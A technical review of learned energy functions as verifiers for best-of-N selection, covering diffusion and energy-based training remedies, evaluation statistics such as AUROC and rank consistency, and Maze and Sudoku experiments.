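*Blindness of score-based methods to isolated components and mixing proportions* (Wenliang and Kanagawa, 2020) proves that the Fisher divergence between two mixtures of the same Gaussians goes to zero as the Gaussians move apart, whatever the weights. In one example, the data came equally from two Gaussians, and a model with weights of 0.1 and 0.9 had a divergence of just $3.8\times10^{-8}$. The paper also proves that a model can have an extra basin far from all the data with almost no increase in the divergence. This is a further danger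 for a verifier, because a wrong answer could lie in that basin.

An earlier paper, *Learning deep kernels for exponential family densities* (2018), points out that a model can learn the relative depths of basins if enough data lie between them, because the gradients there determine those depths. When too few data lie there, it suggests grouping the data into clusters, fitting a model to each and weighting each model by the number of examples in its cluster. This is harder for reasoning, because each new problem has its own set of possible answers and no examples to count.

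Wenliang and Kanagawa note that a model with the wrong weights may still be suitable for denoising, which needs only local gradients. Such a model might also work as a verifier when it compares slightly different versions of one answer. But best-of-N often compares very different answers, such as two routes through a maze, and these are likely to lie in different basins.

### Why many noise levels help

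Diffusion models train on data with many levels of noise, and the noise makes the basins overlap. In the two-Gaussian example, suppose we shrink the data by a factor of six and add enough noise to keep the standard deviation of each Gaussian at 1. The centres move to −1 and 1, and the weights stay at 0.9 and 0.1. The mean squared difference between the gradients for the correct and swapped weights rises from $2.4\times10^{-7}$ to about 1.2, so the two are easy to distinguish in training.

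Dennehy, Muthukumar and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion models recover accurate mixture weights despite score function insensitivity*, use this effect to explain why diffusion models often generate different kinds of output in the right proportions. Sampling starts at high noise, so it can determine an output's basin while the gradients still depend on the weights. They trained models on handwritten digits, 40% ones and 60% eights. The share of ones among the samples had a relative error of 1% with a standard noise schedule and 31% with a schedule designed to make the loss about a tenth as sensitive to the weights, although the digits looked about equally good.

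These results are about samples, and good samples do not guarantee accurate energies at zero noise. Ordinary diffusion training fits the energy's gradient at each noise level but never compares energies across levels. Training at high noise may determine the relative depths of the basins at that level, but the objective does not tie them to the depths at zero noise. It would help if the network varied smoothly with the noise level, which it may happen to do, but training does not require this.

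Training is also least reliable near zero noise. The network must predict a quantity proportional to $\epsilon/\sigma_t$, which grows without limit as the noise level $\sigma_t$ shrinks, so researchers usually set the minimum noise level for training slightly above zero. *When Scores Learn Geometry* reports that, at low noise, the score function carries far more information about the manifold, meaning the set of outputs that resemble the data, than about how probability is spread over that set. The ratio is of order $1/\sigma^2$, or around 10,000 when $\sigma=0.01$. A low-noise energy could therefore reject malformed answers well but rank well-formed ones poorly.

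*Consistent Sampling and Simulation* (Plainer, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shows the effect with a mixture of two Gaussians in two dimensions. Ordinary diffusion sampling recovered both basins. But the model's energy at zero noise had a third basin that was not in the data, and it assigned the wrong probabilities to the basins. Sampling from this energy with Langevin dynamics gave invalid results. This is especially bad for a verifier, because checking the ordinary diffusion samples would not reveal that the energy rates them incorrectly.

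### Tying the noise levels together

If training also fits how fast the energy changes with the noise level, we can compare the depths of two basins. We start in one basin at zero noise, raise the noise until the basins merge, cross over, and lower the noise again into the other basin. Adding up the changes in energy along this route gives the difference in depth.

Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025), in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, train an energy network this way. Let $t$ now be the variance of the noise, so that a noisy example is $y_t=y+\sqrt{t}\,\epsilon$, and let $d$ be the number of dimensions. To the usual denoising objective they add

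$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial E_\theta(y_t,t)}{\partial t}-\frac{d}{2t}+\frac{\lVert y_t-y\rVert^2}{2t^2}\right)^2\right],$$

which is smallest when the energy changes with $t$ at the correct rate. The method also gives an estimate of the partition function. At very high noise, the data are almost Gaussian, so the correct constant is known, and the second objective carries it down to lower noise levels.

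One test of dual score matching used an equal mixture of two Gaussians in 1,000 dimensions, with standard deviations of 1 and 4. Almost all samples from each Gaussian lie close to a sphere, with hardly any data between the two spheres. Ordinary score matching on 100,000 samples gave the wrong energies, even after the best possible correction by a constant. The learned relative energy of the two Gaussians changed when the network was retrained from different random starting parameters. Dual score matching recovered the true energy.

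On ImageNet64, a collection of photographs reduced to 64×64 pixels, the model's average energy on new images was 3.36 bits per dimension, comparable to the best existing models. It could rate 50,000 images in 12 seconds, compared with over three hours for an ordinary diffusion model, but took roughly four times as long to train. Two networks trained on separate sets of 100,000 images gave nearly the same energy to each image.

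Energies that are nearly the same can still contain large errors. Guth and colleagues estimate the discrepancy at about 0.1 decibels per dimension, which is small next to the typical difference between images of about 10 decibels. But over 4,096 dimensions it adds up to about 94 nats, and an error of 2.2 nats is enough to hide a ninefold difference in probability. They calculate that getting the frequencies of different kinds of image right to within 10% would require errors several hundred times smaller. A verifier can tolerate a 94-nat error only if the energies of right and wrong answers differ by much more than that.

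Another remedy uses the Fokker–Planck equation, which describes how a distribution changes as noise is added. For noise of variance $t$, it can be written in terms of the energy as

$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial t}=\tfrac12\big(\Delta E-\lVert\nabla E\rVert^2\big),$$

where $\Delta E$ is the sum of the second derivatives of $E$ with respect to the output's coordinates. An accurate energy satisfies this equation everywhere. Plainer and colleagues found that diffusion models violate it, mainly at low noise, and added a penalty for the squared difference between the two sides. The second derivatives are expensive, so they estimate them from gradients at nearby points.

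They apply the method to molecules, where the gradient of the energy gives the forces between atoms. With the penalty, simulations driven by these forces agreed better with the model's ordinary samples, both for alanine dipeptide, a common small test molecule, and for a single model covering many dipeptides. Applying the penalty at high noise made the samples worse, so they trained separate networks for different noise ranges and penalised only the low range.

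OuYang, Grenioux and Hernández-Lobato (2026), in *A Diffusive Classification Loss for Learning Energy-based Generative Models*, argue that neither remedy reliably recovers the basins' relative depths. The Fokker–Planck equation contains only derivatives of the energy, so raising one isolated basin by a constant changes neither side of the equation, nor does it change the energy's rate of change with noise.

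This objection holds at any single noise level, but the relative depths of the basins can still be learned through high noise, where the basins merge. If the depths are right there and wrong at zero noise, their rate of change with noise level must be wrong somewhere in between. In practice this is difficult because an error of a few nats, spread over many noise levels, is small at each one. The objection is stronger against a penalty that covers only low noise, because if the basins are still separate at the top of that range, the penalty cannot fix their relative depths.

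OuYang and colleagues propose training the network to identify, from its energies alone, which of several noise levels a noisy example came from. This compares the energies of the same output at different levels, while score matching compares neighbouring outputs at the same level. They tested three objectives on a mixture of 40 Gaussians. In the table, classification loss measures how well the energies identify the noise level, and sample error measures the distance between generated samples and the data. Lower is better for both.

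| Training objective | Classification loss, 8 dimensions | Classification loss, 128 dimensions | Sample error, 8 dimensions | Sample error, 128 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score matching only | 9.19 | 383.53 | 0.99 | 1.99 |
| With rate of change | 6.80 | 20.86 | 19.41 | 5.20 |
| With classification | 4.41 | 4.40 | 0.69 | 3.54 |

In 128 dimensions, score matching alone gave the best samples but by far the least consistent energies. The rate-of-change objective, which is essentially that of Guth and colleagues, made the energies much more consistent but the samples worse. Guth and colleagues saw no such drop in quality with images, where their energy network removed noise about as well as an ordinary diffusion network.

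The comparison is biased toward the classification method because that method trains on the same loss that the table reports. But the method also did best in a separate 128-dimensional test that compared the learned energies directly with the true ones. On molecules, it performed about as well as the Fokker–Planck penalty and trained 1.5 to 2.5 times as fast.

### Negative samples that are too easy

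In noise-contrastive estimation, with as many noise outputs as real ones, the model classifies an output $y$ as real with probability

$$P(\text{real}\mid y)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-h(y)}},\qquad h(y)=-E_\theta(y)-c-\log p_{\text{noise}}(y),$$

where $c$ is a learned estimate of $\log Z$. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, this recovers the correct energy. With limited data, the result depends heavily on the choice of noise.

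In Dai and Du's formulas, each real example affects the gradient in proportion to $1-P(\text{real}\mid y)$. This weight is 0.12 when $h=2$ but only $2\times10^{-9}$ when $h=20$. If the energy of such an easy example is too high by 5, the classification loss on it rises from about $2\times10^{-9}$ to $3\times10^{-7}$, far too little to correct the error. Rhodes and colleagues named the gap between distributions this easy to tell apart the density chasm.

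Suppose, for example, that the negative samples fill the 50 blank cells of a standard Sudoku puzzle with random digits. On average, only five or six of the digits will be correct. Only 78,800 of the roughly $5\times10^{47}$ possible fillings are near misses with just one or two wrong digits, so training will practically never include one. The network can separate solutions from negative samples almost perfectly by giving low energy to any grid with few repeated digits. A nearly correct grid, like candidate B in the 4×4 puzzle, could then get an energy as low as the solution's.

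One remedy is to make negative samples by changing a few cells of a solved grid, but if all the negative samples are near misses, nothing in training raises the energy of grids that are badly wrong. Training the energy to separate real grids from corrupted ones also doesn't rank the corrupted grids by how wrong they are, so VFScale also trains the energy to rise with distance from the solution.

Pseudolikelihood training is an extreme case of learning from small changes. It hides one variable at a time, such as a single Sudoku cell, and trains the model to predict it from all the others. It therefore directly fits only the energy differences between answers that differ in one variable. Dai and Du note that this makes the method data-inefficient when distant variables depend on each other. For the energy to compare two fillings that differ in ten cells correctly, it has to be accurate along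 a path of intermediate fillings, most of which never appear in the data.

### Problems unlike the training set

All these methods average their errors over the outputs they see during training. Guth and colleagues say that their objective does not control the energy away from the data, and that current score-based and unnormalised energy-based methods share this limitation. In their 1,000-dimensional example, ordinary score matching learned an accurate gradient only where there were data.

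A verifier often has to score inputs unlike its training data. A new problem may be larger than the training problems or of a different kind. Even on a familiar problem, many candidate answers are wrong, and a training set of solved puzzles contains no wrong answers. The energies of wrong candidates then depend on how the network extrapolates, or on how closely the negative samples used in training resemble the generator's mistakes.

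Training two networks on different halves of the data can reveal some of these errors. If the networks disagree about which candidate has lower energy, the data were not enough to determine the ranking. In the ImageNet64 experiment, networks trained on small sets of images gave very different energies to the same image, and they needed the most data to agree on images with high probability. Agreement is weaker evidence that the ranking is right, since two networks with the same design can make the same mistake, as happened with the house numbers.

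### When the generator and verifier share parameters

If one network both generates and rates the candidates, a single mistake can affect both steps. Suppose the right answer to a problem should have probability 0.9 and each of 100 wrong answers 0.001, but the network gives one of the wrong answers an energy that is too low by 7. After normalization, that wrong answer has probability 0.52 and the right answer 0.43. The generator now produces that wrong answer about half the time, and the verifier ranks it first.

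Best-of-4 then returns the wrong answer whenever it appears among the samples, which happens 95% of the time. The share of right answers falls from 43% with a single sample to 5%, although oracle selection would succeed 89% of the time. A separate verifier with equally large errors would probably do less harm, because its errors would be on other answers, most of which this generator rarely produces.

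In a diffusion model, the sampler and the verifier share only some errors. Sampling uses gradients at many noise levels, while the verifier uses energies at one level. A false dip in the energy at the levels that guide sampling can both attract samples and give them good ratings. An error in the relative depths of isolated basins at zero noise affects the verifier but hardly affects the samples.

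Even if the generator and verifier are separate networks, they may well give low energy to the same wrong answers when both learn from the same data with the same objective. A verifier trained on the generator's own mistakes, with labels showing which answers are wrong, is more likely to catch them, but it needs the labelled data that using the generator's own energy was supposed to avoid.

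## How is agreement between energy and task success measured?

Errors in a learned energy matter to a user only if they change which candidate the user picks or accepts. Several statistics measure how well energies agree with the ground truth. The same energy can score well on one statistic and poorly on another because they measure different kinds of error.

Suppose a model proposes five solutions to a puzzle, at distances 0, 2, 3, 5 and 9 from the correct solution, where distance could be the number of wrong cells. Ranked from lowest energy to highest, the candidates are in the order 2, 0, 3, 5, 9 under energy P, which swaps the best two. Under energy Q, the order is 0, 9, 5, 3, 2, with the correct solution first and the other four reversed.

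| Statistic | Energy P | Energy Q |
|---|---|---|
| Performance-energy consistency | 90% | 40% |
| Kendall's tau | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.9 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.75 | 1 |
| Best-of-5 | wrong | right |

Consistency and both correlations strongly favour P. AUROC and best-of-5 favour Q, and so should a user who wants the puzzle solved.

### Counting pairs in the right order

Performance-energy consistency is the share of candidate pairs that energy and quality put in the same order. Zhang and colleagues, who use it to test VFScale, measure quality by the distance to the known solution. For $N$ candidates to one problem, let $X_i$ be the rank of candidate $i$ by energy and $Y_i$ its rank by distance, lowest first. Then

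$$\text{consistency}=\frac{1}{\binom N2}\sum_{i<j}\mathbb 1\big[(X_i<X_j\text{ and }Y_i<Y_j)\text{ or }(X_i>X_j\text{ and }Y_i>Y_j)\big].$$

Five candidates form ten pairs. Energy P misranks one of them. Energy Q correctly ranks the four pairs that include the solution but misranks the other six.

The formula needs ranks. Zhang and colleagues define $X_i$ and $Y_i$ as ranks in one sentence, but in another they describe $X$ and $Y$ as index arrays, which list the candidates in sorted order. If the order by energy is C, A, B and the order by distance is B, A, C, every pair is reversed, so the consistency is 0%. With A, B and C numbered 1, 2 and 3, the index arrays are (3, 1, 2) and (2, 1, 3), for which the formula gives 67%. It is easy to use index arrays by mistake because standard sorting functions return them. The error is also hard to notice, because both versions give 100% for perfect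 agreement and average 50% for random orders.

Kendall's tau uses the same pairs. If $C$ pairs agree and $D$ pairs disagree, then $\tau=(C-D)/\binom N2$. Without ties, $C+D=\binom N2$, and so

$$\text{consistency}=\frac{1+\tau}{2}.$$

Before adding their new training terms, Zhang and colleagues measured a consistency of about 73%, which is equivalent to a tau of only about 0.46. The percentage looks better than the correlation because a random ranking would average 50% consistency and a tau of zero.

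Spearman's correlation is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two sets of ranks. If $d_i$ is the difference between a candidate's two ranks and there are no ties,

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{N(N^2-1)}.$$

It measures how far candidates are from their proper places, and squaring makes one large displacement count more than several small ones. The squares add up to 2 for P and 20 for Q.

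The Pearson correlation of the raw energies instead tests whether energy rises linearly with distance, which best-of-N doesn't require. It is also sensitive to outliers. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) gives an example in which one extreme point gives noisy data a Pearson correlation of 0.99, although tau is 0.82. A single garbled candidate with a huge energy could inflate a verifier's Pearson correlation in the same way.

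All these statistics count the order of wrong candidates relative to each other, and when N is large they mostly measure that order. If one of 100 candidates is right, only 99 of the 4,950 pairs include it. An energy function that ranked the right candidate last but ordered the rest perfectly would still have 98% consistency. The order of wrong candidates matters for a search that improves candidates step by step, because all of them may still be wrong when it has to choose between them, but it doesn't matter to a user who picks one finished answer and needs it to be right.

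### Telling right answers from wrong ones

If answers are simply right or wrong, the natural statistic is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a random right answer has lower energy than a random wrong one, with half credit for ties:

$$\text{AUROC}=P(E_{\text{right}}<E_{\text{wrong}})+\tfrac12P(E_{\text{right}}=E_{\text{wrong}}).$$

An energy that carries no information gets 0.5. Energy P puts the solution below three of the four wrong candidates, hence 0.75.

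When an energy is used to choose among candidate answers, the measure must compare right and wrong answers to the same question. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calculates AUROC separately for each question and then averages over questions, leaving out those with only right or only wrong answers. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) also compares answers only within a question, but it gives every right-wrong pair equal weight and no credit for ties. Suppose an energy has an AUROC of 1 on a question with five right and five wrong answers, and 0.5 (without ties) on a question with one right and eight wrong. Averaging over the two questions gives 0.75. Averaging over the 33 pairs gives 0.88, because the first question, with its even split, supplies 25 of them.

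AUROC describes a choice between two answers. A user who samples more needs the best-of-N accuracy, the share of problems for which the candidate with the lowest energy is right. Measuring it for several values of N doesn't require new samples each time. An appendix to *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) derives the exact average over all subsets of a larger pool. Sort the $M$ candidates in the pool from lowest energy to highest, and let $c_i$ be 1 if the candidate in place $i$ is right and 0 otherwise. Then

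$$\text{accuracy}(N)=\sum_{i=1}^{M}c_i\,\frac{\binom{M-i}{N-1}}{\binom MN}.$$

The fraction is the chance that a random subset of $N$ candidates contains candidate $i$ and none with lower energy. Here are the results for the pool of five:

| N | Random choice | Energy P | Energy Q and oracle | Share of gap closed by P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| 3 | 20% | 30% | 60% | 25% |
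| 4 | 20% | 20% | 80% | 0% |
| 5 | 20% | 0% | 100% | −25% |

Energy P beats random choice for small N but does worse for N = 5. As the subsets grow, more of them include the near miss at distance 2, which P always ranks above the solution.

The last column of the table divides the verifier's gain by the largest possible gain:

$$\text{share of gap closed}=\frac{\text{accuracy with energy}-\text{accuracy with random choice}}{\text{accuracy with oracle}-\text{accuracy with random choice}}.$$

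*Hindsight Unlocks Robot Test-Time Compute* (2026) expresses a verifier's gain over random choice as the candidate opportunity minus the selection loss. The candidate opportunity is how far oracle selection beats random choice, and the selection loss is how far the verifier falls short of the oracle. Dividing the gain by the candidate opportunity gives the share of gap closed. The split is useful because a small gain can mean either that the pool rarely contained a better candidate or that it did and the verifier missed it.

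For N = 2, the share of the gap between random choice and the oracle that the energy closes is exactly $2\,\text{AUROC}-1$, if AUROC gives every pair equal weight. Which answer is chosen matters only when one is right and the other is wrong. In those cases, random choice succeeds half the time, the oracle always succeeds, and the energy succeeds with probability equal to its AUROC.

At larger N, a verifier with a good AUROC can still choose a poor answer. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) shows this with 32 answers to each school maths problem, sampled from a small language model. The experimenters chose among the answers using a perfect checker after flipping some of its right-or-wrong verdicts.

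| How the answer was chosen | Accuracy | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 20.9% | 0% |
| Checking the format only | 21.3% | 1% |
| Checker with 30% of verdicts flipped | 28.7% | 14% |
| Majority vote | 45.5% | 44% |
| Checker with 10% of verdicts flipped | 53.1% | 57% |
| Perfect checker | 77.2% | 100% |

Randomly flipping 10% of the verdicts gives an AUROC of 0.90. That would close 80% of the gap with two samples, but it closed only 57% with 32 samples. When one answer in 32 is right, about three wrong answers also get a favourable verdict, and the final choice among the favoured answers is random. With 30% of the verdicts flipped, the AUROC is 0.70, and the checker did much worse than a majority vote, which needs no checker.

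### Accepting or refusing a single answer

Energies have no natural threshold, so a user deciding whether to trust a single answer first has to use labelled examples to convert energies into probabilities that an answer is right. The probabilities are calibrated if, for instance, 80% of the answers given a probability of 0.8 are right.

*Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) reports two common measures of the error. Let $p_i$ be the probability for answer $i$, and let $c_i$ again be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The Brier score is the mean squared error over $n$ answers, and the expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bins $B_b$ by their probability and compares averages:

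$$\text{Brier}=\frac1n\sum_i(p_i-c_i)^2,\qquad \text{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{|B_b|}{n}\,\big|\bar p_b-\bar c_b\big|.$$

A verifier can be calibrated without separating right answers from wrong ones, as *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) points out. If half of all answers are right and the verifier gives every answer a 0.5 probability of being right, its ECE is zero but its AUROC is only 0.5. The Brier score does penalise this verifier, which scores 0.25, while a perfect verifier scores zero.

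A user who can refuse answers faces a trade-off between coverage, the share of answers accepted, and selective risk, the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Suppose a model gives one answer to each of five problems, and in order of rising energy these are right, right, wrong, right, wrong. Accepting the one, two, three, four or five lowest-energy answers gives risks of 0%, 0%, 33%, 25% and 40%. Plotting risk against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) describes the usual summary of this curve, the average of these risks, which is about 20% here. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), on identifying molecules from mass spectra, also reports the coverage at a fixed target risk, which is closer to a user's decision. In the example, a user who tolerates a risk of 25% can accept four of the five answers.

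The average risk depends heavily on the answers with the lowest energy. Swapping the first and third answers raises it from 0.20 to 0.50, because a wrong answer in first place counts when there are few others to dilute it. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) proposes dividing the number of wrong answers accepted by the number of all answers, accepted or not. If $a$ is the overall accuracy, the area under the resulting curve is

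$$(1-\text{AUROC})\,a(1-a)+\tfrac12(1-a)^2.$$

The same swap raises this area only from 0.12 to 0.20. The area is the fairer summary for a system that returns most answers. A user who accepts only the few safest answers may prefer the average risk because it is so sensitive to errors among those answers. In either case, the user has to choose the threshold on one set of problems and measure the risk on another.

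### Pooling problems of different difficulty

The AUROC in the last formula compares answers to different problems, as a user does when applying one acceptance threshold to all of them. It can be badly misleading about best-of-N, which chooses among answers to the same problem.

Zhou and colleagues give an example with two questions and ten answers to each. Nine answers to the easy question are right, and all ten are rated one. One answer to the hard question is right, and all ten are rated zero. Pooling the twenty answers gives an AUROC of 0.9, although the ratings are useless for choosing among the answers to either question. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* has a similar example with probabilities. If a model is right 95% of the time on easy questions and 5% on hard ones, giving every answer to an easy question a probability of 0.95 and every answer to a hard one 0.05 is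 perfectly calibrated but doesn't help choose among answers to the same question.

Pooling answers across problems can also give a low score to a verifier that ranks the answers to each problem perfectly. Suppose a hard problem has one right answer with energy 1 and nine wrong ones with energy 2, while an easy problem has nine right answers with energy 11 and one wrong one with energy 12. The AUROC is 1 within each problem but 0.19 over all twenty answers, far below chance, because the easy problem's answers have energies about 10 higher. This can happen because the energies of different problems have no common zero point.

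The effect is large in practice. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* compares four ways of getting a confidence rating from language models and uses the ratings to weight the votes for each answer. Asking the model for a yes-or-no verdict gave the lowest calibration error, 0.005, but it rated the right answer above the wrong one in only 52.2% of pairs from the same question, and weighting the votes saved only 10% of the samples. Using the probability that the model assigns to its answer being true gave a higher calibration error, 0.030, but ranked 62.3% of the pairs correctly and saved 46% of the samples. The four methods rank in the same order by within-question accuracy as by samples saved, but not by calibration error. Four methods are few, but the result is consistent with the two-question example.

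Zenn and Geiping separate four levels of comparison: between sampling methods, between settings of one method, between answers to different prompts, and between repeated answers to one prompt. Only the last is directly relevant to best-of-N, and the correlations they found at that level were much weaker than those between prompts.

### Binning before correlating

A common way to show agreement is to sort answers into bins by energy, plot each bin's share of correct answers against its average energy, and report the correlation. Averaging removes nearly all the scatter, so this correlation can be close to perfect even when energy barely predicts whether an individual answer is correct.

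Suppose 1,000 answers are sorted by energy into ten bins of 100. The bin with the lowest energy has 55 right answers, the next has 54, and so on down to 46. If the energies are evenly spaced, the correlation between the bins' average energy and accuracy is −1. Over the 1,000 individual answers, the correlation is only −0.06 and the AUROC is about 0.53, meaning that a random right answer has lower energy than a random wrong one about 53% of the time. Using fewer bins exaggerates the correlation further, and with two bins it is always 1 or −1 unless the bins have the same average energy or accuracy.

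Zenn and Geiping bin their data this way for comparisons between prompts, using ten equal-sized bins. They note that the binned correlations look more extreme than Spearman correlations on the unbinned data, although the pattern across models and datasets is the same. A binned plot is still useful for seeing the shape of a relationship, such as whether accuracy drops again at the lowest energies. The correlation coefficient of the binned data measures how smooth that shape is and shouldn't replace AUROC.

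### Ties

Right-or-wrong labels produce many ties. Suppose two of ten candidates are right. Only 16 of the 45 pairs contain one right and one wrong answer, and the formula for consistency counts a tied pair as a failure, so a perfect energy would score 36%. If the software breaks ties arbitrarily, a perfect energy averages 68%. Neither score is very informative. AUROC avoids the problem by leaving out pairs with the same label.

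A related difficulty with correlations is that their maximum value depends on how many candidates are right. With many candidates, of which a share $q$ are right, Spearman's correlation with a yes-or-no label cannot exceed $\sqrt{3q(1-q)}$. This limit is 0.87 when half the candidates are right and 0.52 when one in ten is. An average of Spearman correlations over problems thus depends partly on how hard the problems are. A perfect energy has an AUROC of 1 at any difficulty. Zenn and Geiping give the limit for Spearman's correlation as $\sqrt{0.5}$, or about 0.71, but that is the limit for tau-b, a version of Kendall's tau that adjusts for ties.

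Deutsch and colleagues studied ties in the evaluation of machine translation, where experts gave equal ratings to 53% of the pairs of English-to-German translations. In one of their examples, the true ratings of six translations are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. A metric that ties the first four translations but swaps the last two gets 14 of 15 pairs right. A metric that gives all six different ratings in rising order gets only nine right, because it misses the six tied pairs. The rank correlation tau-b is almost the same for both (0.78 and 0.77). Deutsch and colleagues recommend a pairwise accuracy that gives credit for predicting ties. That suits a translation metric, which should give equally good translations the same score, but a verifier that picks one answer doesn't need to score two right answers equally.

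They also found that rounding a metric's ratings into a few coarse levels raised its average correlation by a large margin, because the hardest sentences dropped out of the average. Tau is undefined when all the ratings of one sentence's translations are equal, and evaluators usually exclude such sentences. An energy that gives many candidates the same value could have its average inflated in the same way, so a report should state how many problems each average includes.

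Ties also affect which candidate is selected. If an energy gives every candidate the same value and the program returns the first one on the list, the energy looks perfect whenever the right answer is listed first. Breaking ties at random removes this advantage.

### Distance instead of success, and someone else's candidates

Measuring distance from the solution instead of success can mislead, as energies P and Q show. Distance gives a number for every candidate, even when none is right, and makes more efficient use of a small test, but it assumes that a closer answer is a better one. In a maze with several legal routes, an energy that favors a correct but unrecorded route would score lower on consistency because that route differs from the recorded one. Distance is a reasonable extra statistic for studying the energy landscape, provided that the success rate of the chosen candidates is reported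 alongside it.

The source of the candidates matters just as much. Suppose an energy function always separates right answers from gross errors but does no better than chance at separating them from near misses. Its AUROC is 0.90 on a test where 80% of the wrong answers are gross errors and the rest are near misses, but 0.55 on candidates from a user's generator if 90% of its wrong answers are near misses. Tests on randomly corrupted solutions can overstate performance in this way because random corruption produces mostly gross errors.

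Zhang and colleagues saw something similar with a separate verifier for mazes. Its ratings correlated at 0.99 with the true accuracy of solutions, but its tau was about −0.10 on the diffusion model's own samples. They suggest the verifier could not distinguish between candidates that were all quite good. *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (2026) describes earlier work on language models in which verification worked better when the solver and the verifier were less alike. A test on another model's answers could therefore overstate how well a model judges its own.

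### What a sound test looks like

To test an energy function as a verifier, evaluators should draw a pool of candidates for each problem from the generator that users will run, at the settings they will use. They should label each candidate against the ground truth and have every selection method choose from the same pools. Before looking at the results, they should fix the number of candidates N, the noise level at which they compute the energy, and the main statistic. Otherwise, they could easily try several of each and report the best.

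The ground truth has to be independent of the energy. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) shows why by comparing two ways to get images that match a prompt. The first generates 16 images and uses a vision-language model to choose one, while the second takes a single image from a version of the generator trained with reinforcement learning. People who judged the results for 398 prompts put the single image 5.5 percentage points ahead. There was no gap when a second vision-language model judged the images, because it accepted too many of the first model's mistakes. With an object detector similar to the one used as the reward in training, the gap was almost twice as large as in the human judgments. Each automatic judge favoured the method that relied on a model like itself. This problem does not arise where rules can check the answer, as in Sudoku. Elsewhere, it is worth having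 people check some of the chosen candidates, not just random ones.

The accuracy becomes interpretable when compared with that of random choice, oracle selection and majority vote, which returns the most frequent final answer. Using a verifier is hardest to justify against majority vote, which needs almost no further computation once the samples exist. For outputs that rarely match exactly, such as translations, minimum Bayes risk decoding can replace majority vote.

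An overall average can hide which problems a verifier helps on. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) tests a trained verifier on problems with both right and wrong answers among 32 samples, and splits them by whether most of the answers are right. On the 331 school maths problems where most were right, majority vote chose correctly 99.7% of the time and the verifier 92.7%. Where right answers were in the minority, majority vote chose correctly 19.3% of the time, slightly below the 21.7% of random choice. A verifier can improve much on majority vote only in the second group, so a test should report results per problem, or at least by difficulty. It should also state how many problems had no right answers among the samples and how many had no wrong ones, since every method scores the same on those problems.

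Zhou and colleagues warn against judging ratings by the accuracy of a weighted vote, which depends on the pool of answers as well as the ratings. If four of five answers make the same mistake and are rated 1 each, they outvote a right answer rated 2 by four to two, even though the ratings rank the answers perfectly. Best-of-N on the same pool would return the right answer.

### How much of the result is luck

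Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two sources of chance. If $A$ is the result on a random problem $x$,

$$\operatorname{Var}(A)=\operatorname{Var}_x\big(\mathbb E[A\mid x]\big)+\mathbb E_x\big[\operatorname{Var}(A\mid x)\big].$$

The left term of the sum reflects which problems happen to be in the test, and the right term reflects the randomness of the model's answers to each problem. Drawing more candidates, or averaging over all subsets of a pool, reduces only the right term.

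When each of $m$ problems gives one result, the standard error of a success rate $q$ is $\sqrt{q(1-q)/m}$. For 128 problems and a success rate near 50%, this is 4.4 percentage points, so a 95% interval extends about 9 points either way. The success rates in the VFScale paper are mostly multiples of 1/128, which suggests a test of this size. The paper reports standard deviations of 0.6 to 2.3 points over ten random seeds, but these come from repeated sampling on the same mazes and don't measure how much the results would change with other mazes.

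Pairwise statistics increase the danger. With 161 candidates per problem, 128 problems supply about 1.6 million pairs. If these pairs were treated as independent, the interval around a consistency of 73% would extend less than 0.1 percentage points either way. But all the pairs from one problem share that problem's quirks, and the test contains only 128 problems. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for comparing evaluations, cites earlier work showing that standard errors can more than triple once they account for repeated samples of the same item.

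The remedy is to resample whole problems, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does with questions that appear in several wordings. Each resample consists of 128 problems drawn at random from the original 128, with repeats allowed, and includes all the candidates for each problem drawn. The 95% interval is the range that holds the middle 95% of the statistic's values across a few thousand resamples. This bootstrap works for any of the statistics above, including the share of gap closed, which has no simple formula for its standard error.

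Comparing two energies on the same pools gives much narrower intervals than comparing their separate success rates. Suppose one energy chooses correctly on 64 of 128 problems and the other on 74. If the two results are treated as independent, the difference is 7.8 points, plus or minus 12. But if only one energy is correct on 14 of the problems, and the better energy accounts for 12 of those, the paired interval is 7.8 points plus or minus about 5.6, which excludes zero. Wang estimates that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a difference between two models has to reach 11 points to be significant in an unpaired test and 8 in a paired one. Also averaging over repeated answers lowers this threshold to 2 to 4 points.

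Pairing doesn't help estimate the absolute success rate, which a user needs to decide whether to rely on the verifier at all. If the rate is near 50%, estimating it to within 2 percentage points takes about 2,400 problems.

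## Can a diffusion model judge its own Maze and Sudoku solutions?

Mazes and Sudoku are good tests of an energy function as a verifier because the rules determine whether a solution is correct. VFScale, a diffusion model that rates its own solutions, is trained on mazes of up to 6×6 cells and tested on 15×15 mazes. With only standard training, the model solved 10.9% of the large mazes when it chose the lowest-energy solution out of 161. With VFScale's training, it solved 70.3% using the same procedure. The energy became a useful verifier, but most of the improvement also required better candidates.

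### Two earlier solvers

VFScale builds on two earlier systems, IREM and IRED. Du, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Iterative Reasoning through Energy Minimization*, introduced IREM, a network that gives an energy to a problem $x$ and an answer $y$ together. To solve a problem, IREM starts from a random answer and repeatedly moves it downhill,

$$y\leftarrow y-\lambda\nabla_y E_\theta(x,y),$$

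until the energy stops changing. Training runs a few of these steps and penalises the squared distance between the answer they reach and the right one.

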